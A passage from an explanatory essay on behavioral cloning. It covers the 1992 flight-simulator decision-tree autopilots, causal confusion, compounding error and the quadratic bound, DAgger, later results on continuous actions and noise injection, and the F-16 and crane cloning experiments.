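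All these pilots have the same goal, and a program given that goal and the aircraft's dynamics could use either method. If the program only copies actions, someone has to choose which pilot's method it copies.

### Growing a tree and cutting it back

A decision tree is a set of nested questions with an action at the end of each branch. C4.5 starts with all the examples in one group and looks for the question that best sorts them by action. The measure is *entropy*, which is zero if every example in a group has the same label and rises as the labels get more mixed:

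$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of examples with label $k$.

Suppose a take-off log has 100 events, 50 labeled "pull back" and 50 labeled "level". The entropy is 1. One possible question is whether the nose is more than 4° above the horizon. Suppose the answer is yes for 40 events, all labeled "level". That group has an entropy of 0. The other 60 events are 50 pulls and 10 levels, with an entropy of 0.65. The average entropy, weighted by group size, is 0.39, so the question reduces the uncertainty by 0.61. C4.5 calculates this reduction for many possible questions, corrects it to avoid favoring questions that split the data into many small groups, and picks the best. It then repeats the procedure within each group.

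Without a limit, the program keeps adding branches until it has one for almost every odd event in the log, including the pilot's mistakes. *Pruning* removes such branches. The program can skip any branch that would be based on too few examples, or it can grow the full tree and then cut the branches whose removal doesn't make its predictions less accurate.

The team decided how much to prune the tree by testing it in the simulator. They pruned lightly at first, then a little more after each test, until the rule "broke" and could no longer control the aircraft. They kept the smallest tree that could still fly the aircraft, which made the rules shorter and easier to read. This selection also used information that the log did not contain, because the people running the simulator knew what counted as a successful flight. Pure behavioral cloning fits a policy to recorded actions without such a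 test.

One of the resulting trees worked the elevator during one pilot's take-off:

```
nose more than 4° above the horizon:   level pitch
nose at 4° or lower:
    airspeed zero:                     level pitch
    airspeed above zero:               pitch up 5
```

So the autopilot pulls back hard as soon as the aircraft is moving, before it reaches flying speed, and stops once the nose is 4° up. Pulling back this early is presumably harmless, because the elevator has little effect while the aircraft is rolling slowly.

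The nose does not stop at 4°. Sammut reported that it usually reached about 11°, close to what the pilot achieved, and he attributed the difference to the delay. If the nose rises at a rate $q$ while the last commands are still in the queue, the final angle is roughly

$$\theta_{\text{final}} \approx 4^\circ + q\,\tau .$$

The pilot wanted to climb at around 11°, but that number appears nowhere in the tree. The angle results from the 4° threshold, the lag, and the way this aircraft responds to its elevator. In an aircraft that pitched up twice as fast, the same tree would produce a climb at something like 18°. The rule is easy to read, but a reader could not tell from it what the pilot was trying to do.

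### What the trees could fly

A complete autopilot needed 28 decision trees, one for each of the four controls in each of the seven stages. A program translated the trees into if-statements in C and linked them to the simulator.

The left turn in stage 4 shows how separate trees can work together. The trees that flew it were complicated, so Sammut printed versions he had deliberately pruned too far. In these, the rollers tree banks the aircraft left until the wings are tilted 8°, then stops rolling, and rolls gently right once the heading has passed 114°. Taken literally, this rule would also roll the aircraft right at the start of the turn, since the initial heading of 330° is greater than 114°. Perhaps the heavy pruning removed a test. The elevator tree leaves the pitch alone while the wings are within 2° of level, pulls back gently between 2° and 10°, and pulls harder beyond that.

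A pilot makes a steep turn by banking and pulling back together. The roller and elevator trees reproduce this coordination, although neither refers to the other. The rollers tilt the wings, and the elevator tree, which takes the tilt as an input, responds. C4.5 never had to learn the coordination explicitly, because the aircraft's dynamics linked the two controls.

The autopilot completed the flight plan and landed. In a later paper, *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, Šuc, Bratko and Sammut confirmed that the early autopilots could complete a flight, but wrote that the rules were hard to understand and coped poorly with noise and with variations in the flight plan.

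The first of these complaints is serious, given that readability was the reason for using trees at all. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, counted the lines of C code in the rules built by the 1992 method, for comparison with their own method, GRAIL, which separates goals from actions:

| Stage | Flights | Training examples | Lines of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 30 | 1,804 | 221 |
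| Landing | 30 | 8,428 | 8,542 |

The landing rules take up 8,542 lines of if-statements in C, while ALVINN's entire network had only 4,950 weights. A tree is longer in C than in C4.5's own notation, but by less than a factor of two. Even allowing for that, the rules have more than one line for every two training examples, which is closer to storing the log than to summarizing it. They are too long for anyone to learn how to land an aircraft by reading them.

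### Smoother than the pilot

Sammut reported that the autopilot flew very smoothly, which he called a "clean-up effect". Michie and his colleagues had seen the same effect in their 1990 pole-balancing work. A pilot's log contains slips, and corrections needed only because of a moment's inattention. These differ from flight to flight, while the intended actions recur. After 30 flights over the same course, the intended actions are in the majority in most parts of the tree, and pruning removes the branches that grew around the slips. Sammut also described a study of crane operators by Urbancic and Bratko, in which the clone outperformed the person who had trained it.

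A policy that averages over many performances can indeed be steadier than any one of them, just as the average of several guesses is often better than a typical guess. But the flight experiment had another source of smoothness besides pruning. A tree could output an abrupt jump from one setting to another, which no human hand could produce, so the team added a second buffer that set each control to the average of its recent values. Sammut wrote that a larger buffer made the changes gentler. Some of the smooth flying must therefore have come from this hand-written averaging step, and Sammut gave no figures that would separate its effect from that of pruning.

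The clean-up also removes only errors that vary. If a pilot always flares too late on landing, the late flare is the majority action, and the tree will reproduce it.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

C4.5 builds trees from whatever predicts the pilot's actions, and an action's effect can predict it as well as its cause does. For example, the thrust tree had airspeed among its inputs. Opening the throttle makes an aircraft go faster, but in the log, high thrust simply occurs with high airspeed and low thrust with low airspeed. A rule that sets thrust according to airspeed can therefore match the log well while reversing cause and effect.

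The time lag pairs each action with an earlier state, but it doesn't prevent this because pilots leave the throttle alone for long periods. As Sammut describes the logging, a change in any control produced a record of all of them. If the pilot nudged the stick in the middle of stage 2, the log gained an example that paired an airspeed with the thrust setting that had produced it, which might have been chosen minutes before the lag began.

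Such a rule works as long as the speed is already right. If the aircraft slows down for some other reason, the rule sets the low thrust that went with low speeds in the log, and it slows down further, whereas a pilot in level flight would open the throttle. A rule that gave low thrust at low speed would also never get the aircraft moving on the runway.

Pruning does not reliably remove questions that reverse cause and effect. It removes a question if the tree predicts the pilot's actions about as well without it, and a question that reverses cause and effect can be one of the best predictors available. More data from the same kind of flight would not help either, because the correlation would be just as strong there. If a clone is readable, anyone familiar with aircraft could see that such a rule was wrong, but this applies to short rules and hardly to those for landing.

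Much later, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) named this fault "causal misidentification" in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They explain that behavioral cloning trains a model to predict the expert's actions without any information about what causes what. Giving the learner more information can therefore make it perform worse, because each additional input is another possible false cause. The standard example, retold in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If a model can see the light, it may learn to brake only when the light is on. Such a model has low training error but never starts to brake on the road.

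Several inputs could mislead the 1992 trees. One was the remaining fuel, which falls steadily during a flight, so a tree could use it as a clock. The settings of the other controls were also inputs, so the flaps tree, for instance, could test the thrust. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a closely related problem, in which a clone learns to repeat the previous action because people usually keep doing what they were just doing. The flight team avoided the most direct form of that error, since no tree received the earlier setting of its own control. But if a pilot habitually changed two controls together, each change could become the cue for the other, and the autopilot might then make neither.

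The solution de Haan and colleagues proposed would have been hard to carry out with only finished logs. It relies on *interventions*, which means either letting the learner act and observing the result, or asking the expert what to do in chosen situations. Either would quickly expose a reversed thrust rule, because an autopilot that cuts the throttle when it is slow will lose even more speed. The team was informally using the first method when it pruned, flew and pruned again.

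### Smooth flights leave few recoveries

Sammut called the flight rules brittle, meaning that they could not handle disturbances or much variation in the starting conditions. One reason he gave was that the logs contained few examples of recovery. Once the aircraft is at the right altitude and heading in still air, the pilot has nothing more to do, so the log contains little about how to get back there. Pomerleau had already concluded that careful drivers also provide too few examples of recovery.

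The simulator made things worse by logging only changes, so it recorded nothing while the pilot left the controls alone. Camacho and Brazdil later sampled a simulated F-16 ten times a second and found 36 samples without a control change for each one with a change. All 30 flights in the 1992 work followed the same plan, and Camacho and Brazdil pointed out that this approach allowed little variety in the situations it recorded.

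The clean-up effect also conflicts with learning to recover from mistakes. A pilot who makes few mistakes leaves few examples of recovery, and pruning tends to cut branches that rest on few examples. C4.5 cannot easily distinguish a rare, well-judged recovery from a rare slip. Pomerleau had faced a similar ambiguity when he chose which examples to discard from his buffer.

Sammut described work by Arentz in 1994 that added random disturbances, such as turbulence, to the simulated flight. When these pushed the aircraft off course, the pilot brought it back, so the logs contained many recoveries. Rules trained on these logs coped much better with varying conditions. This method has a clear advantage over ALVINN's shifted images because a person made every correction, so the clone learned how this pilot returns to course rather than how the designer thought a pilot should. It also avoids the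 difficulties that put Pomerleau off deliberate swerving. The pilot never steers away from the course, so nothing needs to be left out of the log, and there is no risk of injury in a simulator.

The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what sort of disturbances to add. Training in turbulence teaches the clone to recover from gusts of about the same size, but not to handle a jammed throttle or a different destination.

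### Where the goals came from

The copied part of the autopilot was smaller than it may seem. Camacho and Brazdil described the 1992 controller as having two levels. At the lower level were the trees, which C4.5 had induced from the logs. The upper level was hand-written, and its only job was to take the stages in order. In symbols, the autopilot computed

$$a_t = \hat\pi_k(s_{t-\tau}), \qquad k \in \{1,\dots,7\},$$

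where $\hat\pi_k$ stands for the four trees of stage $k$, and a piece of C code chose $k$ by checking whether the aircraft had reached the end of the present stage.

Shiraz and Sammut explained that each stage needs its own strategy because the pilot has different goals at different points in the flight. An aircraft at 1,500 feet with its wings level might be climbing in stage 1 or descending in stage 6, and the two cases call for opposite actions. Position and heading would often distinguish them, and a single large tree might have learned to use those. But the experimenters had already given the pilots the list of stages, so they gave the learning program what Sammut called "the same advantage".

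That is reasonable as engineering, and it matches Sammut's view that operators can usually state their goals even if they cannot explain their skill. But it limits the conclusions the experiment can support, because the program learned only how a pilot gets from one hand-chosen point to the next. People supplied the points and their order, and judged during pruning whether the aircraft had reached them.

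The stage code contained little information about goals. It could detect that a stage was over, but the trees did not receive the target as an input, and nothing measured how far the aircraft was from it. Sammut called these "very gross goal specifications". His example was a pilot in level flight who notices that the aircraft is too low, knows that it has to climb, and then chooses between more throttle and a higher nose. The clone has no step for deciding to climb. It has a threshold for each control, taken from flights in which the target was always the same, and the target's influence is spread across all the thresholds.

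Suppose someone wanted the aircraft to come out of its left turn on a heading of 90° instead of 140° to 180°. They could change the end of stage 4 in the hand-written code in a minute, but the rollers tree would still hold the bank until the heading passed 114°, so the aircraft would still be turning when it passed through 90°. To fix that, they would have to find and alter the right numbers in the trees or ask the pilot for another 30 flights.

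## Why small copying errors grow

ALVINN and the flight trees were very different programs, but both needed examples of recovering from errors, which a careful demonstrator does not supply. This need comes from behavioral cloning itself, so any other kind of program trained the same way would share it.

Supervised learning normally assumes that a program's outputs don't affect its later inputs. If a program that reads postcodes misreads one envelope, the next is just as legible, but if a program that learned to drive by copying a person steers slightly too far left, its next camera image is taken from slightly too far left. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) calls the first kind of error independent and says the second kind cascades.

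The *state distribution* of a policy is how often each state occurs when that policy is in control. Write $d_{\pi^*}$ for the demonstrator's state distribution and $d_{\hat\pi}$ for the clone's. Cloning looks for a policy that makes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(\hat\pi(s),\pi^*(s))\big]$$

small, but a passenger in the van cares about the same average taken over $d_{\hat\pi}$. The two averages agree if the clone never errs. Otherwise each error moves the clone toward states with few or no examples in the traces, where it is likelier to err again. This is *compounding error*.

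Testing the clone on held-out traces won't reveal the problem, because those traces also come from $d_{\pi^*}$. Bagnell describes a program that learned to steer in a racing game. Its held-out error was close to its training error, but it still drove off the road, even after training on a very large set of examples.

### One mistake and no way back

Suppose a clone has a 1 percent chance of choosing the wrong action at each step while it is in familiar states. Its first mistake takes it into states that the traces don't contain, and it gets every later step wrong as well. The chance that it has made no mistake by step $t$ is $0.99^t$, so step $t$ is wrong with probability $1-0.99^t$. Over 100 steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

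$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^t\big) \approx 100-62.8 = 37.2 .$$

If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number would be 1.

| Steps | Wrong steps if mistakes have no after-effects | Wrong steps if the clone never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of wrong steps by about 70. After that, the growth slows only because nearly every step is already wrong.

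Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent reduces the clone's wrong steps in 100 from 37 to 4.9. If the error rate stays at 1 percent but the clone has a 20 percent chance, at each step after a mistake, of getting back to familiar states, it makes about 4.6 wrong steps in 100 and about 47 in 1,000. In this example, a modest ability to recover reduces wrong steps slightly more than a tenfold improvement in copying does, and it also makes them grow linearly with the number of steps.

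### The quadratic bound

Pomerleau and Sammut described this problem in words, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) credits Pomerleau with first observing it, in a 1989 paper. Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) showed mathematically that the loss from compounding errors can grow with the square of the task's length. This mathematical theory came more than a decade after Russell's 1998 proposal, so it cannot have been a reason for that proposal.

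Let the task last $T$ steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost under policy $\pi$. If $\epsilon$ is the clone's average error rate on the demonstrator's states, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

One way to derive this goes as follows.

1. Imagine that the demonstrator and the clone start in the same state and have the same luck, so that any randomness in the dynamics comes out the same way for both. They pass through identical states until the first step at which they choose different actions.
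2. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the clone would choose differently in the state that the demonstrator reaches at step $t$. These chances average $\epsilon$, so they add up to $T\epsilon$. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$.
3. Assume the worst after that. From step $t$ on, the clone pays 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ remaining steps, and the demonstrator pays nothing.
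4. The expected extra cost is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon .$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps it can affect. For the clone with the 1 percent error rate, the bound is $100^2\times0.01=100$, which is the total number of steps, so it is uninformative. The exact figure is lower because the errors are spread evenly over the run, and later mistakes can affect fewer steps.

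Mistakes reach the bound only if they come at the start. One example is a task with three states: a fork, a road and a ditch. At the fork, going left leads to the road and going right leads to the ditch. After that, going left keeps the car where it is, and going right in the ditch returns it to the road. The demonstrator always goes left at the fork, so the ditch never appears in the traces.

Suppose the clone goes the wrong way at the fork with probability $\epsilon T$ and makes no errors on the road. The fork is one of the $T$ steps, so the average error rate on the demonstrator's states is $\epsilon$. The correct action in every training example is "left", so a clone that lands in the ditch keeps going left and stays there. A run that starts with a wrong turn therefore has $T$ wrong actions, and the expected number per run is $\epsilon T\times T=T^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an average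 error rate of 0.1 percent, the clone takes the wrong turn one time in ten and the expected number of wrong actions is 10, which equals the bound.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the total cost in the 2010 example as $(1-\epsilon T)J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$. The fork has the same total, with the demonstrator's own cost, $J(\pi^*)$, equal to zero. The paper also cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training the program always gets the correct previous item, but in use it gets its own last prediction. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps at an error rate of 1 percent. The formula applies to a sequence with only two possible items, where a second slip cancels the first. Even with these recoveries, the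 number of mistakes grows quadratically with the number of steps as long as $\epsilon T$ is small.

Bagnell adds that the effective $T$ is how long one mistake can go on causing others, which may be shorter than the whole task. If a van always returns to the center of its lane within five seconds, its effective $T$ is the number of steps in five seconds, however long the road is.

### Labels for the states the clone reaches

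The clone in the ditch needs one more training example, showing that it should go right from there. The demonstrator could supply this example, but only if someone asks what to do in the ditch.

Ross and Bagnell's simplest method trains a separate policy for each time step. The policy for step 1 learns from the demonstrator's first actions. That policy then takes the first step, the policy for step 2 learns from what the demonstrator does next, and so on. Each policy therefore trains on the states it will meet in use, including any caused by earlier mistakes. The method is impractical for a long drive, which would need thousands of policies.

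Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), needs only one policy at a time:

1. Train a clone on the demonstrator's traces.
2. Put the clone in control. In each state that it reaches, record the action that the demonstrator would take there, without carrying it out.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new clone on the whole collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and at the end keep the clone that performs best in a separate test.

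To see why this changes the growth rate, let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. Let $\epsilon$ now be the clone's error rate on its *own* states. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon .$$

The proof uses runs in which the clone controls the first $t$ steps and the demonstrator controls the rest. The run is a pure demonstration when $t=0$ and is controlled entirely by the clone when $t=T$. Moving the handover one step later replaces one of the demonstrator's actions with one of the clone's, in a state the clone has reached. This adds at most $u$ times the chance that the two would disagree there. Over all $T$ such changes, the total added is at most $uT\epsilon$.

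At the fork, a wrong action costs 1 and the demonstrator gets the car out of the ditch without any further wrong actions, so $u=1$. Once the clone has the missing example, its expected cost falls from 10 to 0.1, even if it still takes the wrong turn one time in ten. Suppose instead that the wrong turn leads over a cliff and every step at the bottom costs 1. Then even the demonstrator could not recover, so $u=T$, the bound is quadratic again, and the demonstrator's labels don't help.

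The guarantee also requires the program to fit all of DAgger's examples, which come from many more kinds of states than the original traces. According to Bagnell, either the examples become too hard to fit to within $\epsilon$, or at least one of the policies along the way has a total error of about $T\epsilon$.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person demonstrated the steering, and the controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image. Ordinary cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were so similar. Bagnell reports that the kart fell three or four times per lap with cloning. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds of labeling and never fell after 15.

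In the DAgger experiments with Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The clone sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there because it had no example of what to do. More demonstrations didn't help, but DAgger's later rounds included these positions, so the clone learned to get unstuck.

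In a test on handwritten words, the program read one letter at a time and used its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. Ordinary training got 83.6 percent of the letters right and DAgger got 85.5 percent. The gain was small in this case because most of the input was the image of the letter, which an earlier mistake could not change.

In DAgger, a human demonstrator has the odd task of continuing to show how they would steer while the car does something else. Sammut thought skilled operators react without conscious access to what they are doing. Such people seem unlikely to react normally when the machine doesn't respond to their steering. On a real van, someone would also have to let the clone make mistakes.

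*Feedback in Imitation Learning* disputes de Haan and colleagues' diagnosis of causal misidentification and treats such cases as especially visible examples of the mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and the states the learner reaches. Both descriptions fit the reversed throttle rule, and under either one, having a pilot label the slow states would correct the rule.

### When longer tasks carry no extra penalty

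The quadratic bound takes the error rate $\epsilon$ as given. In practice, the error rate depends on how many traces the program had, and longer traces contain more examples. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore fixed the number of traces, $n$, and worked out how the clone's total loss depends on the length of the task. They found that plain cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests, provided that:

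- the program can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, a condition called *realizability*;
- the same parameters serve every step, as in a single network that steers throughout the drive;
- training minimizes the *logarithmic loss*, $-\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)$, which is large when the clone gives a low probability to the action that the demonstrator took;
- the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state.

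If the program chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$, and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the clone's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} .$$

The formula does not include the length of the task. If each of the $T$ steps can earn up to 1, then $R=T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with the task's length, as with DAgger.

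The proof measures error per run instead of per step. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run. A run with no departure loses nothing, and any other run loses at most $R$, so the expected shortfall is at most $R\rho$. $\rho$ is the same whether the demonstrator acts and the clone's choices are checked against it, or the clone acts and the demonstrator's choices are checked, because the two runs are identical up to the first departure. An error measured on the demonstrator's states therefore applies to the clone's states without an extra factor of $T$. Training with the logarithmic loss on $n$ complete traces reduces $\rho$ to the order of $\log|\Pi|/n$.

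The fork shows how this fits with the quadratic bound. However long the road is, $n$ traces contain $n$ examples of the fork. A program that can learn the right turn from these examples might have roughly a $1/n$ chance of getting it wrong. The fork is one step in $T$, so $\epsilon$ is about $1/(nT)$ and $T^2\epsilon$ is about $T/n$. A longer road makes a wrong turn worse, but it also lowers the average error rate, so one factor of $T$ cancels.

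Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, no method can improve on linear growth for every set of policies, even if it uses labels and knows the dynamics. Labels can still help if each step has a separate policy. If the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the number of traces that cloning needs can again grow with the square of the task's length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the clones worse relative to the demonstrator.

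This seems to conflict with the kart that kept falling off the track however many laps the person drove. Realizability probably explains the difference. Bagnell calls a linear controller perfectly adequate for the kart, and DAgger found one that stays on the track. But the theorem requires a linear controller that reproduces the person's steering exactly, which is much harder than staying on the track. If no such controller exists, cloning can only approximate the person's steering, and extra laps don't change which approximation is best. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) deals with programs that cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, and it favors methods that let the learner train on states from its own runs.

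The 1990s programs were probably in the same position as the kart. Pomerleau's networks had four or five hidden units, and the flight trees were not given the scenery that the pilots had used to decide when to turn, so neither could be expected to match a person exactly.

### Actions that can be slightly wrong

The bounds so far treat each action as either right or wrong. But a steering angle is continuous, so a clone will almost never match it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give the example of a program that learns a function of one variable from $n$ exact samples. The typical size of its error can shrink like $1/n$ while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. The right-or-wrong measure then gives $\epsilon=1$ however good the clone is, which makes the quadratic bound useless. We instead need to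 know how fast small numerical errors grow.

They can grow exponentially, even on machines that look easy to control. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the machine is *exponentially stable*, which means that the effect of a disturbance shrinks over time like $\rho^t$ for some $\rho$ below 1. They assume this both for the machine left alone and for the machine with the demonstrator in control. The demonstrator's policy is smooth and involves no randomness. Even so, they construct a family of tasks in which a clone can have a small error on the demonstrator's states, of size $\epsilon_n$ after $n$ traces, while its expected extra cost in use is at least

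$$C\min\{1.05^{\,T}\epsilon_n,\; c\}$$

on some task in the family. Here $C$ and $c$ are constants, and $c$ depends on how abruptly the clone's policy may change from one state to the next. Over 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000. The result covers every training method that produces a smooth policy which depends only on the present state, with or without a fixed amount of random noise.

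The trouble comes from not knowing the dynamics. Imagine two machines with a deviation $x$ that halves at each step if nobody does anything. On machine A the operator's correction $u$ adds to the deviation, and on machine B it subtracts:

$$\text{A: } x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+u_t, \qquad \text{B: } x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t-u_t .$$

If an operator on machine A always sets $u=-x$, each deviation is half as large as the last and on the opposite side. On machine B, the same rule makes each deviation one and a half times as large as the last, so a deviation of 1 millimeter grows to more than 3 meters after 20 steps.

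In this simple case, a clone that doesn't know which machine it is on could do nothing and stay safe. That doesn't work in Simchowitz and colleagues' higher-dimensional construction, because a clone that does nothing would copy the demonstrator badly in the states that the traces contain. The traces also contain too little information to tell the possible machines apart, and any smooth policy that copies well in those states amplifies deviations on at least one of the machines.

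They also simulated a difficult system of this kind. Ordinary cloning had large compounding errors. Setting the controls to zero or choosing them at random produced larger errors at first, but these did not build up because the system was stable. By the end, both methods did better than all the learned policies.

The result also covers reward inference if the program has only the traces and cannot interact with the machine. If the dynamics are known, the program can limit itself to policies that keep the machine stable, which avoids the exponential growth, though the calculation may be slow. Foster and colleagues also cite work in which known dynamics, or a chance to practice without the demonstrator, improve how inverse reinforcement learning scales with the length of the task. Any advantage of reward inference against compounding errors would therefore come largely from step 2 of the procedure,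 where the program obtains the dynamics, rather than from the inferred reward itself.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the machine can be unstable, there are tasks on which copying errors grow exponentially for any method that learns only from ordinary traces. The theorem shows this only for some unstable tasks, so it does not contradict early successes such as Tolat and Widrow's clone, which balanced an unstable system, a pole on a cart. But those successes did not guarantee that copying would work on other machines.

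### Acting in chunks and adding noise

Simchowitz and colleagues also found that simple cloning works even on an unstable machine if the demonstrator keeps it stable and the demonstrator's states are sufficiently spread out instead of lying along a narrow path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two practical ways to keep errors from growing exponentially without repeatedly consulting the demonstrator.

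One remedy is *action chunking*, which is common in present-day robotics. The clone observes the state, chooses a short sequence of actions, and carries out the whole sequence before it observes again. If the machine is stable when left alone, errors grow because of how the clone reacts to them. A long enough chunk gives the machine time to damp out a deviation before the clone can react badly to it. Many robots are stable in this way because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the clone specifies.

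In the equations for a driver in a lane, a car with its wheels straight keeps whatever heading it has, so a small heading error carries it further from the center at every step. A policy cloned from the driver would let the car drift for longer if it carried out long sequences of actions without checking the car's position.

For machines that are not stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues change the training data by adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions during some of the demonstrations. The demonstrator's later actions then show how to recover. The noise can have the same size in every direction and doesn't have to adapt to the clone's mistakes. It works because it pushes the machine in the directions in which a clone's own wrong actions would push it. The demonstrator must be able to recover from such pushes, which is the same kind of requirement as a small $u$ in the linear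 bound.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on two simulated robots. On a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, enough noise worked about as well as more complex methods that collect data in several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, noise was more reliable than DAgger, which could do badly because the early clones performed so poorly. Noise also lets a human demonstrator stay in control and see the machine respond.

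### What this means for the 1990s remedies

The best-supported 1990s remedy is Arentz's addition of turbulence and other disturbances to the simulated flights. Zhang and colleagues' noise has nearly the same effect, though it enters through the controls, while turbulence acts on the aircraft directly. Gusts and a clone's mistakes can also push an aircraft in different ways. Still, the theory explains why rules trained on flights with disturbances should cope better.

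The support for Pomerleau's shifted images is more qualified. They spread the training states to either side of the driver's path, which is the kind of coverage that Simchowitz and colleagues' positive result requires, and Bagnell credits Pomerleau's techniques with handling this sort of mismatch well. However, the theorem assumes that the demonstrator supplied the action in every state, whereas ALVINN was in effect cloning a mixture of the driver and the pure-pursuit formula. The guarantee would apply to ALVINN only if that mixture kept the van stable. The geometry suggests that it did, and the test drives support this.

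The theory also supports having the driver swerve deliberately, which Pomerleau rejected, because the training data would then have shown how a person steers back on course. If a program had disturbed the steering instead, the data would have contained no deliberate swerves for the network to learn, but few drivers would have agreed to this in traffic.

Sammut's team decided how far to prune the trees by running test flights, which tested each autopilot in the states it reached by itself. DAgger does much the same when it chooses the best clone at the end. The team could use these flights to reject a tree that failed to recover, but not to teach a tree how to recover, because nobody recorded what the pilot would have done at the point of failure.

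Pomerleau's buffer guards against forgetting, as DAgger's growing collection of examples does, but the buffer adds no examples of recovering from errors. More flights over the same course in still air would have added few such examples, and the extra flights would have helped much only if the trees could represent the pilot's policy almost exactly.

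## How the clones held up when tested

By the mid-1990s, clones had flown aircraft, moved loads with cranes and balanced poles, all in simulation. Most tests repeated the demonstrator's task. Some researchers also changed the starting position or added disturbances, but they rarely reported success rates.

### The F-16 autopilot and its correction

Rui Camacho applied the Cessna experiment's method to a simulated F-16 fighter at the Turing Institute. In *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, Michie and Camacho (1994) described an autopilot with 72 learned behaviors, compared with 28 trees for the Cessna. As in the Cessna autopilot, a flight plan switched to a separate set of behaviors for each stage. They reported that such autopilots kept the F-16 under tighter control than the person whose records they were trained on, another case of the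 clean-up effect.

A year later they published "Behavioral Cloning: A Correction" in *AI Magazine*, Vol. 16 No. 2 (1995). Camacho and Brazdil later wrote that the experiments of 1992 and 1994 had shown that the autopilots were not robust.

An autopilot can fly under tight control and still lack robustness. On the mission it was trained on, it can hold its course more steadily than the pilot because pruning has removed the pilot's slips, but this doesn't show that it can handle a flight that starts at a different altitude. Readers told that a program flies "under tighter control" than a human will probably assume that it can also do the other things the human can do, such as recover from a bad start.

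Camacho and Brazdil partly blamed the form of the rules. The 1992 and 1994 autopilots needed a memorized control setting for each situation or range of situations, and the two researchers conjectured that people don't handle complex control tasks this way. They gave no success rate for either autopilot under changed conditions.

### Swinging loads

In 1994, Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko ran crane experiments on a simulator with the dimensions and masses of real cranes in the port of Koper. The operator had to move the trolley 60 meters, lengthen the rope from 20 to 32 meters, and leave the load hanging still, using separate controls for the forces on the trolley and the rope.

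*Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) described how six volunteers learned the task from a display of six columns, one for each state variable, without being told that they were operating a crane. Each had 200 trials, which took eight to ten hours. A trial succeeded if all six variables stayed within their target ranges for eight seconds. It failed if any variable went out of bounds or three minutes ran out. All six eventually succeeded, though one still felt very unsure. According to Sammut, another six volunteers who saw a picture of the crane did no better.

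The hard part is controlling the swing that begins when the trolley speeds up and the load lags behind. Beginners slow down and wait for the swing to die away. An experienced operator starts the trolley, slows it so that the load overtakes it, and speeds up again to catch the load just above the target. A full swing on a rope of 20 to 32 meters takes roughly 9 to 11 seconds, and the fastest recorded run took 51 seconds, so its operator had only about five swings to get the timing right.

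Urbančič and Bratko cloned the operators with regression trees, which predict a number instead of a category, and did not divide the task into stages. Sammut, who describes the work second-hand and gives no success rate, says the rules could not cope with much variation in the starting conditions or with disturbances along the way.

Suc and Bratko, who reused the traces, reported that tree controllers usually failed when the starting conditions changed. The main problem was a large swing as the trolley approached its target. Their own controllers, which combined a learned path with a learned model of the dynamics, succeeded in 162 of 180 runs with altered starting positions and rope angles. They gave no comparable count for the trees, so the size of the difference is unknown.

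They also found that traces from slow, cautious operators were by far the most useful for training the trees. A cautious operator avoids large swings, so a clone can finish the job without having to remove one. This is a problem for the method, because the few operators who were much faster than everyone else turned out to be the hardest to copy, and the method's appeal for cranes was that it might capture their skill.

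### At least one success in every domain

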